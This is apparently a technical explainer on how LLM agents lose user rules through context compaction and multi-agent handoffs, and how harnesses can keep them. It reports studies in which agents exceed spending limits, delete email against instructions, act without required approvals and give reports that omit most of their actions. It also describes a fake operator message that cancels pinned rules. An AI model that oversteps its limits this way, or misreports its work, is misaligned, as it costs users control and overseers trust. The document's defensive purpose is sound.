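| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM-5.1 looked safe in the main experiment because it wrote good summaries. When it worked from DeepSeek's summaries, it broke the rule about half the time. Chen's conclusion that the summariser, not the agent, causes the failure is mostly right, but the agent matters too. Averaged across agents, the violation rate ranged from 9% with GLM's summaries to 60% with DeepSeek's. Averaged across summarisers, it ranged from 29% with Claude as the agent to 55% with DeepSeek. A developer who upgrades the agent's model but keeps a weak summariser will probably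 leave much of the problem unfixed.

The effect also depended on the kind of rule. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for soft rules, which are specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit or a required data-centre region. It raised them by only 6 points for hard norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, because the models usually refuse such requests even without being told. A tester who tests compaction by asking the agent to do something plainly dangerous may therefore conclude that compaction is safe. The $300 purchase limit is a soft rule, and violations of Chen's closest equivalent, a $100 limit, rose by 43 points.

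The 30% figure comes from aggressive compaction. When Chen varied the summary length, the violation rate was 7% at 300 words and 28% at 15 words. But an agent that works all day can go through several compactions, and over four rounds the violation rate rose to 78%.

Existing software has the same problem. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the agent, violations reached 65% with a summarising component in LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, and 95% with the summariser from LangMem, a related memory library. They reached 100% with a component in Microsoft's AutoGen that drops the oldest messages. Each figure is from 20 episodes.

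### Good scores can hide lost rules

Most developers judge compaction by whether the agent still finishes its task. Salle and colleagues ran that test with stronger models and much longer jobs than Chen used. The agents had to reproduce research papers, rebuild existing programs from scratch, and train small language models. Salle and colleagues varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, so some runs compacted once or not at all and others more than 20 times.

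Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have context windows of about a million tokens, scored about the same at every threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored about 0.60 on reproducing papers at the higher thresholds but 0.38 at the lowest. Salle and colleagues suggest that the scores hold up because the goal is fixed and the agent's work is on disk. If the summary omits a detail of the code, the agent can open the file again.

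A rule that exists only in the conversation has no such backup. The program-rebuilding task had three rules against cheating: no copying the original, no internet access, and no wrapping the original in new code. On average, the summary was missing 0.92 of these rules after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth, and 2.65 after the thirtieth, even though the summarising prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist.

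It is tempting to treat each compaction as an independent chance of losing a rule, but the numbers do not fit that. If every rule had the same 0.92/3, or 31%, chance of disappearing each time, the share remaining after ten compactions would be

$$\left(1 - \frac{0.92}{3}\right)^{10} \approx 0.026$$

That is between 2% and 3%, but the share that remained was (3 − 1.93)/3, or about 36%. The losses therefore cannot be independent and equally likely, and some rules, in some runs, are much less likely to be lost than others.

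If summaries always preserved a third of the rules and lost half of the rest each time, a third of all rules would disappear at the first compaction, and about a third would remain after the tenth. The real pattern is messier, since rules kept disappearing after the tenth compaction, but differences between models clearly contribute to it. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

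The later summaries also come mostly from models that drop more rules, because those models compact more often. At the lowest threshold, Opus compacted about 5 times per run and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28 times. This may account for some of the apparent rise. Neither a single compaction nor an average across models predicts rule survival well, so developers should measure it for the particular model, over as many compactions as a real job involves.

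Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions between people and coding agents. Summaries preserved 81% of 269 user instructions, a better result than on ConPACT. But many of those instructions described what to build, and summaries lost only 6% of these. They lost 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone, such as "don't touch the payment code."

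The evidence that these losses led to violations is less clear. In the program-rebuilding runs, agents later broke 0.6% of the rules that a summary had dropped and 0.3% of those it had kept. In the real sessions, among instructions that came up again, they broke 29% of the dropped ones and 19% of the kept ones. Both differences are in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance.

This is consistent with Chen, whose sessions always end with a request for the forbidden action. In ordinary work, an agent may never have a reason to take that action. A lost rule is more dangerous when the task often gives the agent a reason to break it, and cleaning an inbox gives it a reason to delete something at every step.

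An investigator who finds a violation should also check when it first happened. Ten of the 12 Claude Opus 4.6 runs that broke a rule did so before any compaction, so the summary did not cause those violations. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex usually broke a rule after a summary had omitted it, but their summaries omitted so many rules that this timing is weak evidence that the omissions caused the violations.

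### Keeping rules out of the summary

The simplest repair is to leave the rules out of the summary. In *pinning*, the harness keeps the rules in a separate list and inserts them word for word after every compaction. Chen's version added about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero for all seven models. It also did not make the agents overcautious, as they completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was just left in the full history.

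The harness first has to identify the rules. Wang and colleagues used a small model to read each user message as it arrives and save any lasting instruction to a list. The model saved 90–95% of the rules, and agents given the list chose the compliant option 93–96% of the time. It did worst on rules about actions, such as waiting for the user's approval, missing about one in eight. Users should therefore be able to see and correct the list.

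A pinned rule can also become outdated. Wang and colleagues' extractor adds new rules and skips duplicates but doesn't retire old ones, so the harness should mark superseded rules on the list as it would in any other memory store.

Saving the rule to a file may not protect it as well as pinning does. After Yue's incident, the agent wrote her condition into MEMORY.md, a file of lasting notes whose contents survive compaction, according to Tom's Hardware. But in Chen's tests, compaction raised violations by 45 points when the rule came from a memory entry, almost as much as when it came from a user message (50 points). Compaction had no effect when the rule was in a system message that the harness preserved. A developer should therefore read the first request the harness sends after compaction to confirm that the harness has reloaded the file.

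Pinning failed in one of Chen's tests, where a recent message was disguised as an update from the system's operator and cancelled the pinned rules. Violations rose from 0% to 17%, and labelling the rules as impossible to override in conversation only reduced this to 10%. The model cannot reliably distinguish a real update from a fake one when both are text in its context. Chen concludes that a complete fix requires a separate channel for the operator's authority.

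### Limits outside the prompt

The harness can enforce some rules itself. For example, if it tracks monthly spending and rejects any purchase that would take the total above $300, the limit holds even if the model forgets it. Few rules are enforced this way. Shah and Kathrotia cite an analysis of the instruction files that developers write for agents, which found that 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness.

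Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness also store each approval outside the prompt and count how many times the agent uses it. The agent then cannot use a "yes" to one purchase to make a second, and summarising the conversation cannot turn approval for a keyboard into general permission to buy equipment. They also cite work in which the harness queued external actions and validated them before carrying them out, which reduced irreversible mistakes.

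The control has to cover every route to the action. Yue's agent was deleting email with shell commands, so disabling a "delete email" button in the harness would not have stopped it, but giving the agent an account that could read email and not delete it would have. The control also has to check the exact command that will run. The OpenClaw release that extended the stop phrases also fixed cases where the command shown to the user for approval differed from the one the computer executed, and cases where a command wrapped inside several others got past the approval check.

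An emergency stop should also be built outside the model. OpenClaw still requires the stop phrase to be the entire message, so "please stop deleting my email" would probably not work. A button that ends the process does not depend on wording. It should also end any command the agent has started, since a deletion loop may continue after the model has stopped.

Rules that call for judgement are harder to enforce in code, because no simple check can decide whether an email is "obviously out of date" or a supplier is trustworthy. For such rules, the developer can pin the rule in the agent's context and limit the damage a mistake can do, for example by letting the agent move emails to a folder but not empty it.

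### When an action succeeds but the reply is lost

Code that enforces a limit needs an accurate record of what has happened, and a lost reply can make that record wrong. Suppose the user's limit is $300 and the agent has spent $120. It then orders a $90 headset. The shop accepts the order, but the connection fails before the confirmation arrives, so the harness reports a timeout. The agent assumes the order failed and places it again.

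The shop now has two orders, and the user has spent the whole $300. The agent's record shows one order and a total of $210. If the agent then buys a $60 keyboard, its record will show $270, which is within the limit, while the user is actually $60 over. The error came from treating a missing reply as proof that the order hadn't gone through, not from anything lost by the model or the summary.

When a purchase times out, the harness should report "outcome unknown" and help the agent find out whether the order went through. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 purchases time out, and half of those orders went through. An agent that always retries will make 10 duplicate purchases, while one that never retries will leave the user without 10 things they needed.

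The standard remedy in payment systems is a unique request identifier, often called an idempotency key:

1. Before the first attempt, the harness creates an identifier for this purchase and saves it outside the context.
2. It sends the identifier with the order.
3. If no reply arrives, it sends the same order again with the same identifier.
4. The shop recognises the identifier and returns the original confirmation instead of creating another order.

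The identifier has to stay the same across every attempt at the same intended purchase. The model usually retries by writing a new tool call, so a harness that creates a new identifier for every call would make the retry look like a separate order. The identifier also has to survive compaction and restarts, so it should not exist only in the conversation. If the user does want two headsets, the second purchase gets its own identifier.

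Both sides also have to compare identifiers in the same form. A telephone service could deliver the same notification to OpenClaw twice, which could trigger the agent's actions again. A fix in the same release detects these repeats, even when the two copies encode the same signature differently. Another fix stopped duplicate messages on Telegram.

The opposite error also occurs. When a Telegram message had no displayable content, OpenClaw could record it as delivered even though nothing had been sent. The release made the harness report a failure instead. Without that change, a user who asks "did you tell them?" would get a confident yes, and the agent's records would support it, so an investigator has to check whether the message arrived on the recipient's side.

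Many services do not accept request identifiers. With these services, the agent can check the shop's order history before repeating the order, although a new order may take a while to appear. In the meantime, the harness should count the $90 as spent. This might block a legitimate purchase for a few minutes, but it keeps the user within the limit. If the check is still inconclusive and the action is expensive, the agent should ask the user.

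Shah and Kathrotia point out that removing a step from an agent's prompt does not undo a request the agent has already sent. Removing the step can also lead the agent to send the request again, because the prompt no longer includes the first attempt.

### When the world changes after the agent looks

An agent's record can also go out of date. Suppose an agent reads a budget file on Friday, when the limit is $300, and the user closes the session. On Saturday the finance department lowers the limit in the file to $200. On Monday the user resumes the session, and the harness restores the conversation exactly. The model's context still contains the $300 limit, and nothing in it shows that the file has changed.

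Compaction can make this harder to notice. The original context shows that the agent read the figure from a file, and when. A summary may keep only "the limit is $300", which looks like a settled fact. Summaries should record where such a value came from and when the agent read it, so that the agent knows what to check.

The basic remedy is for the agent to reread a file before acting on it. In a long session, the harness can reduce rereading by storing a version number or a *hash* (a short code computed from the file's contents) each time the agent reads a file. When the session resumes, the harness compares the stored values with those of the current files and lists the changed files for the model. It should also check the budget file before a purchase, even if the session was never interrupted.

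The harness can apply the same check when the agent edits a file. It allows the edit only if the file is still the version the agent read. Otherwise, it returns the new contents and asks the model to reconsider. This is safer than rereading the file just before the edit, because the file could still change in between. The check does not detect changes that reach the agent some other way, such as an email announcing that the limit no longer applies.

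Salle and colleagues' results give some indirect support for re-reading. If their explanation is right, the newer models kept their scores through many compactions because they could return to the files on disk. But having the information on disk is not always enough. In one version of the experiment, the harness saved the full history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. No model improved beyond the margin of error, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score for reproducing papers dropped from 0.38 to about 0.24.

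Re-reading also takes time. In the GPT-5.3-Codex runs with the most compactions, the agent spent most of its steps in loops, opening the same files and repeating the same tests. Each repetition used more of the context and brought the next compaction closer. It makes sense to require a fresh read before actions that are hard to reverse, and before other actions only when the version has changed.

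After a fresh read, the old contents may still be in the context, and the model can use the wrong copy. The harness can prevent this by replacing the outdated tool result with a short placeholder. In the budget example, the model would then see the $200 limit and a note that an earlier reading of the file is out of date. Salle and colleagues tested a broader version that cleared old tool results whether or not they were outdated, and every model's scores on reproducing papers stayed close to normal.

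## Checking what survives a handoff in a pipeline

An agent that loses a detail to compaction can often reopen the file the detail came from, but the next agent in a pipeline may not know the file exists. If the handoff contains nothing about a spending limit, the next agent can't tell whether its predecessor found no limit, never looked for one, or found one and left it out.

Agents leave most of what they did out of their reports. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared coding agents' reports on their own work with the logs of 5,115 sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions. Some omission is unavoidable because a complete report would be as long as the log, but an omission matters if the next agent needs the missing information.

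A handoff can lose information in three ways, which need different repairs. The agent writing the handoff can omit a fact, such as the $120 the user has already spent this month. It can weaken a rule, so that "do not exceed $300" becomes "try to keep costs down". Or the next agent may need something the first agent has not yet worked out, so a summary of the first agent's conclusions will not contain it.

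### Facts lost before and during the handoff

*Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) measures losses in a system that diagnoses faults from Linux kernel traces, which are detailed logs of the operating system's activity. Several workers investigate, and a final phase writes the diagnosis from what they hand over. The paper describes five points where the harness affects what reaches the next step.

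| Point | Problem | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Tool result to model | The harness cuts long results | It cut 34% of 11,189 results |
| Model to finished work | A worker runs out of steps | 51% of 554 workers stopped at exactly the limit |
| Work to retained history | The harness resends old history | Keeping more of it raised token use from 303,000 to 545,000 in one comparison |
| Worker to final phase | A worker hands over nothing | 98 of 554 workers |
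| One run to the next | Nothing carries over | A deliberate choice, to keep runs independent |

The third problem adds overhead but doesn't destroy any information. The fourth is the clearest case of a receiver assuming that what wasn't reported didn't exist. Workers could choose whether to hand over their findings, and the final phase could not tell a worker that found nothing from one that failed to report.

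Information can be lost before the handoff, when a worker never receives what it would need to pass on. In 720 runs of a fault-diagnosis agent, the largest prompt filled only 5.75% of the context window, but the harness still cut each long result at a fixed number of characters, which removed whatever came last. When results were cut, the list with evidence about programs already running when the trace began reached the model in 4.7% of calls, while another list from the same results reached it in 99.3%. The agent diagnosed between 0 and 24 of every 60 faults in those already-running programs, compared with 40 to 55 of every 60 in newly started ones.

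A controlled experiment did not confirm that the cut caused the wrong diagnoses. With the cut in place, the agent identified a newly started culprit in 15 of 15 runs, compared with 14 of 15 without it. The culprit was the busiest process in the trace, so the agent could find it in other results, though it made a median of 68 tool calls instead of 53. On a production trace with a less obvious culprit, the agent was right in 3 of 6 runs with the repaired harness and in 0 of 5 with the cut. These are too few runs to show whether the cut made the difference. An investigator who finds a missing fact should therefore still test whether its absence changed the answer.

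The repaired harness cut long results only between complete records and passed findings on automatically. Two of the seven agent frameworks that Sehgal and colleagues examined have the harness's original fault of cutting tool output by position, and one of them deletes the middle of any output longer than 20,000 characters. A developer can also require every worker to report a status, such as "found nothing", "did not look" or "stopped early", so that a missing report always means something went wrong.

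### Rules that turn into advice

Summaries often keep a fact but drop the restrictions on its use. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied handoffs in areas such as scheduling and human resources, where a message might include a private detail along with "do not put this in the report". They scored how well such restrictions survived, from 0 (lost completely) to 1 (kept word for word). Ordinary summaries scored about 0.80. When summaries were limited to 25 words, the score fell to about 0.57, even though almost all the facts needed for the task survived. If the restriction is lost, the next agent receives the private detail without any sign that its use was restricted.

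A restriction that survives a handoff can still fail if its wording is vague. When the restriction was as vague as "use discretion", GPT-5-mini disclosed the restricted detail in 73% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-32B in 50%. Explicit restrictions reduced disclosure to under 15% in all three models tested.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, looked at rules that require an agent to stop. They describe such a blocker with four fields:

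- **Stop status:** the action is not allowed yet.
- **Prerequisite:** what has to happen first.
- **Owner:** who can make it happen.
- **Fallback:** what the agent may do in the meantime.

In one set of experiments, a reviewer with full information identified what was blocking the action, a writer produced the handoff, and an executor chose an action from it. The reviewer identified the blocker correctly in all 1,296 episodes, so any loss of that information happened later. In one example, nobody had given the security approval required for sharing a document. The writer mentioned the approval but called it a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline. The executor acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the document anyway.

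| How the writer treated the blocker | Handoffs that weakened it | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| Passed it on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Compressed the text but kept the fields | 27.8% | 0% |
| Compressed the text over several stages | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Left the approval to the next agent | 76.7% | 60.8% |

The 97.2% figure includes handoffs that lost only part of the blocker, which is one reason the rate of forbidden actions is so much lower. The experiment also only simulated the separate stages, with one model writing all of them in a single response. The executor was told not to treat a mere caveat as a reason to stop, so an agent with more freedom to question the handoff might do better. In the main experiments, GPT-5.4-mini took no forbidden actions, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro took them in 43% of episodes without its reasoning mode and 58% with it.

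To test a repair, Sun and colleagues took 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, and ran each through two executors. The executors recognised the blocker in 6.2% of runs and chose the forbidden action in 85.2%. After the researchers inserted all four fields with the correct contents, recognition rose to 99.2% and forbidden actions fell to 0%.

Leaving out only the stop status produced forbidden actions in 7.0% of runs, while leaving out any other single field produced none. In a related test with newly written handoffs, adding the stop status alone reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to 0%. Adding the prerequisite alone reduced them only to 73.4%. An agent may know that approval is missing and still proceed, so the handoff has to make clear that the missing approval forbids the action.

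The researchers also left the 64 handoffs unchanged and told the executor to check for authorisation before acting. This reduced forbidden actions to 1.6%, and a stricter instruction reduced them to 0%. Such a check is worth having, but it does not replace repairing the handoffs, because 95.3% of them still had a weakened blocker, which any later agent without the same instruction would inherit. A test of only the final action would rate this system as highly as one with sound handoffs.

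Writers can also make the opposite mistake and add rules or permissions that nobody gave. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, found unsupported restrictions in 1.2% and 2.4% of summaries from two models, and unsupported approvals in 0.1% and 1.3%. These are minimum figures, because readers examined only summaries that an automatic filter had flagged. False approvals were rarer but did more harm. Replacing them with neutral text reduced unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, although a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 in 48. A handoff check should therefore trace each permission back to its source.

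### Knowledge the sender had not yet worked out

In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In one of them, the agent sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and must discover that two of the lamps indicate the correct dial settings. Each attempt, or life, earns a score from 0 to 5. The rules stay the same between lives, but the starting situation changes, so a memorised sequence of moves is useless.

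The rules of every world fit into 300 characters. All six models tested scored at least 4.61 on average when given a note of that length from the world's designer, and none scored above 2.21 with no information. So if an agent's note lacks the rules, the length limit alone doesn't explain why.

Liu compared one agent that played eight lives and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that each played one life. Each agent in the chain received a 300-character note from the one before and wrote a new note for the next. With four of the six models, the last agent in the chain scored about as well as the single agent had after four lives. With the other two, its score matched the single agent's after 2.5 and 3 lives. The chains lost between 19% and 48% of what the single agent gained from experience.

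Two more arrangements show where the loss came from. The table gives GPT-6.1 Sol's scores from its later lives in the ten worlds where its loss was greatest.

| Arrangement | What the note's writer could read | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| One agent plays every life | No note | 4.24 |
| A new agent receives the full record each time | No note | 4.29 |
| A new agent receives a 300-character note | The full record of every life so far | 3.47 |
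| A new agent receives a 300-character note | The previous note and one life | 1.65 |

Each row changes one thing from the row above, so the total loss of 2.59 points splits into three parts:

$$\underbrace{(4.24 - 4.29)}_{\text{changing the agent}} + \underbrace{(4.29 - 3.47)}_{\text{summarising once}} + \underbrace{(3.47 - 1.65)}_{\text{summarising repeatedly}} = -0.05 + 0.82 + 1.82$$

Changing the agent caused no measurable loss, although with only ten worlds the true effect could be about half a point either way. Writing each note from the full record recovered 1.82 of the 2.59 points lost, or 70%. GPT-6 Astra recovered 82%, but the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra recovered only 40%. Because Liu chose the worlds with the greatest losses, chance may have exaggerated these figures. Across all 56 worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol recovered 0.39 of 0.64 points, or about 61%.

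Liu's explanation is that an agent can notice some rules only by comparing several lives. The first agent sees a lamp blink, doesn't know that this matters, and leaves it out of the note. The second agent sees the lamp stay dim but has nothing to compare it with. GPT-6.1 Sol's notes fit this account. A rule that was right in one note was still right in the next 89% of the time, but a missing rule appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. In worlds that the model could solve within two lives, the chain lost almost nothing.

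A pipeline should keep the full record outside the agents' contexts and give it to whichever agent writes the next handoff. This takes storage, and the writer uses tokens to read the record, but the receiver's context stays small. When nobody can keep the record, a longer note is the next best option. Raising the note limit from 300 to 1,500 characters increased GPT-6.1 Sol's score from 1.65 to 3.83 in the ten worlds, probably because the longer notes had room for observations that the writer could not yet explain.

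These worlds are artificial, and real work may lose more or less. The nearest evidence from real software is *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026), which interrupted a coding agent at 181 points and had other agents take over. Successors given the first agent's full event log needed 57–59% fewer steps than those given only the code, and successors given notes needed 20–46% fewer. All three successor models also solved the largest share of tasks with the log, but the median opening prompt was about nine times as long with the log as with notes.

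### Why fixed fields helped with blockers and not with hidden rules

Structured handoffs made little difference in Liu's worlds, although the blocker experiments strongly support them. When Liu asked writers to keep a ledger of what they had confirmed, ruled out and left open, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.57, compared with 1.65 for an ordinary note. Asking writers to revise the previous note instead of writing a new one raised the score only to 1.98.

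The difference is what the writer knew. In the blocker experiments, the reviewer had already reached the right judgement, and in the repair test the researchers filled in the fields themselves. In Liu's worlds, the writer often had no correct rule to put in the ledger. A field can preserve a judgement only if someone has already reached it.

*Facts Without Rules* also shows that a field's effect depends on its content. A field listing who was allowed to see each private detail, taken from the correct answers, stopped every disclosure in 48 tests of each main model. When the researchers corrupted the list, the agent disclosed the detail in 44 of 48 tests, as often as with no restriction.

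Even when a rule is in the user's request, an agent has to copy it correctly. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, asked an agent to record each requirement as an exact quotation along with a condition that code could check. Code then discarded any quotation that was not in the request and tested the final decision against the remaining conditions. With Qwen3-8B, this code caught 78.7% of the decisions that broke a requirement, while a model acting as checker caught 59.0%. Supplying a correct list of requirements eliminated the remaining violations, so those violations came from errors in the initial extraction. With two other models and no attacker, however, the method let through slightly more violations than an ordinary structured handoff.

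In *Handoff Debt*, solve rates with structured and free-form notes were within 1.2 percentage points of each other for every successor agent. In one task, only the structured note led to a solution, because it identified the bug, the relevant test and the remaining doubt. In another, the structured note left it unclear whether the tests had passed, and the successor failed where those with free-form notes or the full log succeeded. It makes sense for a note to have fields for what the next agent must not miss and space for anything else. Brevity alone is a poor goal, since *What Should Agents Say?* (2026) found that full transcripts are wasteful but short messages can omit what the receiver needs.

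### How errors spread in longer pipelines

An error can spread further in a pipeline with more stages. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduced one error early in a chain of calculations and counted how many later stages it corrupted. The average rose from 0.93 in a three-stage chain to 4.67 in a seven-stage chain. Some of this growth is built into the test, because each stage uses the previous stage's result. The test also simulated the pipeline by running a single Claude model through the stages.

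When a tool failed visibly, the model redid the calculation itself and the error didn't spread, but it almost never recovered from a plausible wrong value in its input, and retrying only repeated the error. In one test, a model acting as a checker recovered from 67% of these hidden errors when the researchers gave it the correct earlier value, but from only 8% without it. A checking agent that sees only the handoff has the same problem as the receiver, because it has no correct earlier value to compare against.

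An error can also become harder to recognise as agents rework it. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted wrong figures in a pipeline of four agents that turned company filings into financial reports. The first agent extracts a cost of $71.2 billion, for example, when the true cost is $63.1 billion. The second calculates a percentage increase from it, the third explains the increase as a supply-chain problem, and the fourth approves the text because it is consistent. A GPT-4o judge without access to the filings noticed 72.0% of the planted errors after the first stage and 50.9% after the last. (These models are old, so current ones may notice more.)

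Checking the figures against reference data after every handoff reduced the share of errors in the final report to 16.2%, compared with 58.4% for a single check at the end. This comparison exaggerates the advantage of early checks, because the final check could report errors but not correct them. Still, the first check alone caught 75.4% of the errors, and all three together caught 76.9%. A developer who can run only one check should probably put it after the first handoff, while the figures are still easy to compare with their source.

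In about a third of the cases where a check caught an error, the next agent dropped the wrong figure but didn't use the correction, which left a gap in the report. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Local Errors to System Failures* that an agent can reject, revise or adopt a wrong statement, and that the final answer doesn't show which it did. When they gave retrieved documents to the agent that most needed help, accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points, with 16% more tokens used.

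### Handing over the purchase limit

Suppose the user has a $300 monthly limit, has spent $120, and asks for a new monitor. One agent researches the options and a second places the order. A bad handoff might look like this:

> The user needs a monitor by Friday. The best match is a $240 model from the usual shop. The budget is about $300 a month, so try to keep costs down. The next step is to place the order.

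Nothing in this handoff is false. But it leaves out the $120 and turns the limit into advice, so the second agent will probably buy the monitor and take the month's total to $360. A better handoff keeps the four blocker fields and adds what the second agent needs to check them:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | "Please order me a monitor by Friday." |
| Stop status | Do not order the $240 monitor. |
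| Prerequisite | Approval for $60 above the limit ($120 + $240 = $360). Nobody has given it. |
| Owner | The finance manager. Agents cannot approve it. |
| Fallback | Ask for approval, or order a monitor with a final price of $180 or less. |
| Sources | User's message of 2 March: "The limit is now $300 a month." This replaces $500. Order log, read on 3 March at 10:15. |
| Not checked | Whether any other order is awaiting confirmation. |
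| Unexplained | This shop listed a keyboard at $100 but charged $120. |
| Full record | The location of the first agent's transcript. |

The "not checked" entry keeps the second agent from assuming that whatever the handoff leaves out is fine. The "unexplained" entry passes on an observation that the first agent hasn't understood. If the shop adds 20% to every order, a monitor listed at $170 will cost $204 and bring the total to $324. An agent that knew only the listed price would expect a total of $290 and go ahead.

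To check a real handoff, a person can work through these steps:

1. List what the next step requires, using the original request and the full record, before reading the handoff. Otherwise it is easy to overlook what the handoff omits.
2. Find each item in the handoff. Check that binding rules are still binding and that every permission has a source.
3. If something is missing, have a model write the handoff again from the full record. If the item now appears, the earlier summarising probably lost it. If not, look for it in the record by hand, since the agents may never have worked it out.
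4. Correct the handoff, run the receiving agent several times with its tools disconnected from real accounts, and look at what it does next.

The last step is necessary because, as *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) found, a model may repeat an operation even when the handoff correctly records it as complete. If the second agent orders another monitor despite a clear record of the first order, rewriting the handoff won't help. The developer should instead change the agent's instructions or have the harness block the duplicate.

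## Preventing conflicts when agents change the same state at once

In a pipeline, one agent stops before the next begins, so no other agent changes a budget file while a purchasing agent decides what to order. Agents that work at the same time lack this protection. Each can read correct information, reason correctly from it and report success, yet the combined result can still be wrong.

In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded such a case on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of servers that share the work of running many programs. A faulty update had left three services running a bad version of their software. One agent had to find and repair every affected service. Another had to prepare a canary of the geo service, a trial copy that would later receive a small share of real traffic.

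| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Before 4.5 s | The repair agent lists the services and finds three with the bad version |
| 4.5 s | The canary agent reads geo's version, which is still bad |
| 6.1 s | The canary agent creates the canary with the same version |
| 8.2 s | The repair agent fixes the three services on its list |

Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the bad version. No alarm went off because the canary wasn't receiving traffic yet. The repair agent saw the canary in its final check but decided it was outside the task.

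This is a *stale read*, which happens when an agent acts on something that another agent has changed since the first one read it. The repair agent worked from a list that had become incomplete, and the canary agent finished without learning that geo had a new version.

*Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, describes simpler conflicts. The table shows three of them, with invented times, and adds an example of two purchases from the same $300 balance.

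| Time | Stale read | Lost update | Late correction | Two purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | A reads a file that contains the function `f_A` | A and B read the same version of a file | A sends B and C a plan | A and B read a balance of $300 |
| 10:02 | B renames the function to `func_A` | A saves the file with one function made faster | B sends a correction while C is still reasoning about the plan | A spends $200 |
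| 10:03 | A saves code that calls `f_A` | B saves its own copy with a different function fixed | C carries out the original plan | B spends $200 |
| Result | The code fails because `f_A` no longer exists | A's faster function is gone | The correction has no effect | The user is $100 over the limit |

In a *lost update*, one agent's change silently overwrites another's because both started from the same old version. The two purchases can also cause a lost update if each agent subtracts $200 from $300 and writes "$100 left" in the balance file. The shop then has orders for $400, but an investigator who reads only that file will see a balance within the limit.

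### Why slow reasoning widens the danger

An ordinary program often reads a value and acts on it within milliseconds. A language model may reason for seconds or minutes between those two steps, and other agents can change the value several times in the meantime.

Suppose ten agents share a file, and each changes it at random, on average once every 20 minutes. One of them reads the file and reasons for two minutes. The other nine together make 9/20 = 0.45 changes a minute, or 0.9 in two minutes. The chance of at least one change is

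$$1 - e^{-0.9} \approx 0.59$$

During a program step that takes 50 milliseconds, the expected number of changes is 0.000375, so the chance of at least one is about 0.04%. A change is about 1,600 times as likely during the model's pause.

The formula assumes that the agents make their changes independently and at a constant average rate. Real agents work in bursts, and a manager may keep them apart, so the true figure could be higher or lower. The formula also counts changes that don't matter to the agent.

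If the agents spread the same number of changes evenly over ten files, the chance for any one file falls to about 9%. But coding agents often search a whole project before they start, and an agent that relies on all ten files again faces a 59% chance. Halving the reasoning time to one minute would reduce the 59% to 36%, while doubling the number of agents to 20 instead would raise it to 85%.

### Consistency and isolation

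Yang and colleagues use two terms from database research to describe what goes wrong. *Consistency* means the combined effects of the agents' actions do not contradict each other. For example, code that calls a function by its old name is inconsistent with the file that contains the new name. *Isolation* means that each agent works as if no other agent were active.

The strictest form of isolation, *serializability*, requires the result to match what the agents would have produced by working one after another, in some order. The result in the canary case matches neither order. If the repair agent had gone first, the canary agent would have copied the good version, and if the canary agent had gone first, the repair agent would have found a fourth service to fix. With the two purchases, whichever agent went second would have found only $100 left.

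An investigator can test a failure against this definition by running the same tasks one at a time, several times in each order. If the failure still occurs, running the tasks simultaneously is not its only cause and may not be a cause at all.

Yang and colleagues suggest that agents in a debate can tolerate weaker isolation because they mostly work on their own arguments, while agents that edit the same code may need serializability, the strictest form of isolation.

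### Ownership, locks and version checks

The simplest way to prevent conflicts is fixed ownership, where only one agent may change each file. According to Lyu and colleagues, Claude Code tells the agents in a team to work on separate sets of files. Fixed ownership prevents lost updates but not stale reads. The two agents in the canary case already followed this kind of rule: one only changed existing services, and the other only created a new one. The developer also has to know in advance what each agent will need to change, which is often impossible when agents plan as they go.

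A lock makes other agents wait until one agent has finished with a file. In the usual database method, called two-phase locking, a program locks everything it reads or writes and releases the locks only when it has finished. This works well when a program finishes in milliseconds, but an agent may hold its locks for minutes, and it locks a lot because it reads so widely.

Locks can also cause a *deadlock*, in which two agents each wait for something the other has locked. When Lyu and colleagues ran the canary case with locks, the agents deadlocked after about 16 seconds. The system cancelled the work of the canary agent, which had to wait about 21 seconds before starting again. The result was correct, but the run took 53.1 seconds, compared with 50.2 when the agents took turns.

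A version check lets agents work without waiting. Before accepting an agent's work, the system checks whether anything the agent read has changed, and if so, the agent starts again. In the canary case, the restart threw away about 32 seconds of work, and the whole process took 63.7 seconds.

The check also has to run at the end of the task. When the canary agent created its copy, geo's version had not changed yet, so a check just before that write would have passed. And the harness has to track everything the agent has read, including lists and search results. Lyu and colleagues cite a system that reconstructs each agent's reads from network traffic and missed 74% of them on one coding workload.

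For a spending limit, a developer can avoid most of these costs by locking the balance for only a few milliseconds:

1. Before placing an order, the harness asks a database to reserve $200.
2. The database checks the balance and subtracts the $200 in one indivisible step, which leaves $100.
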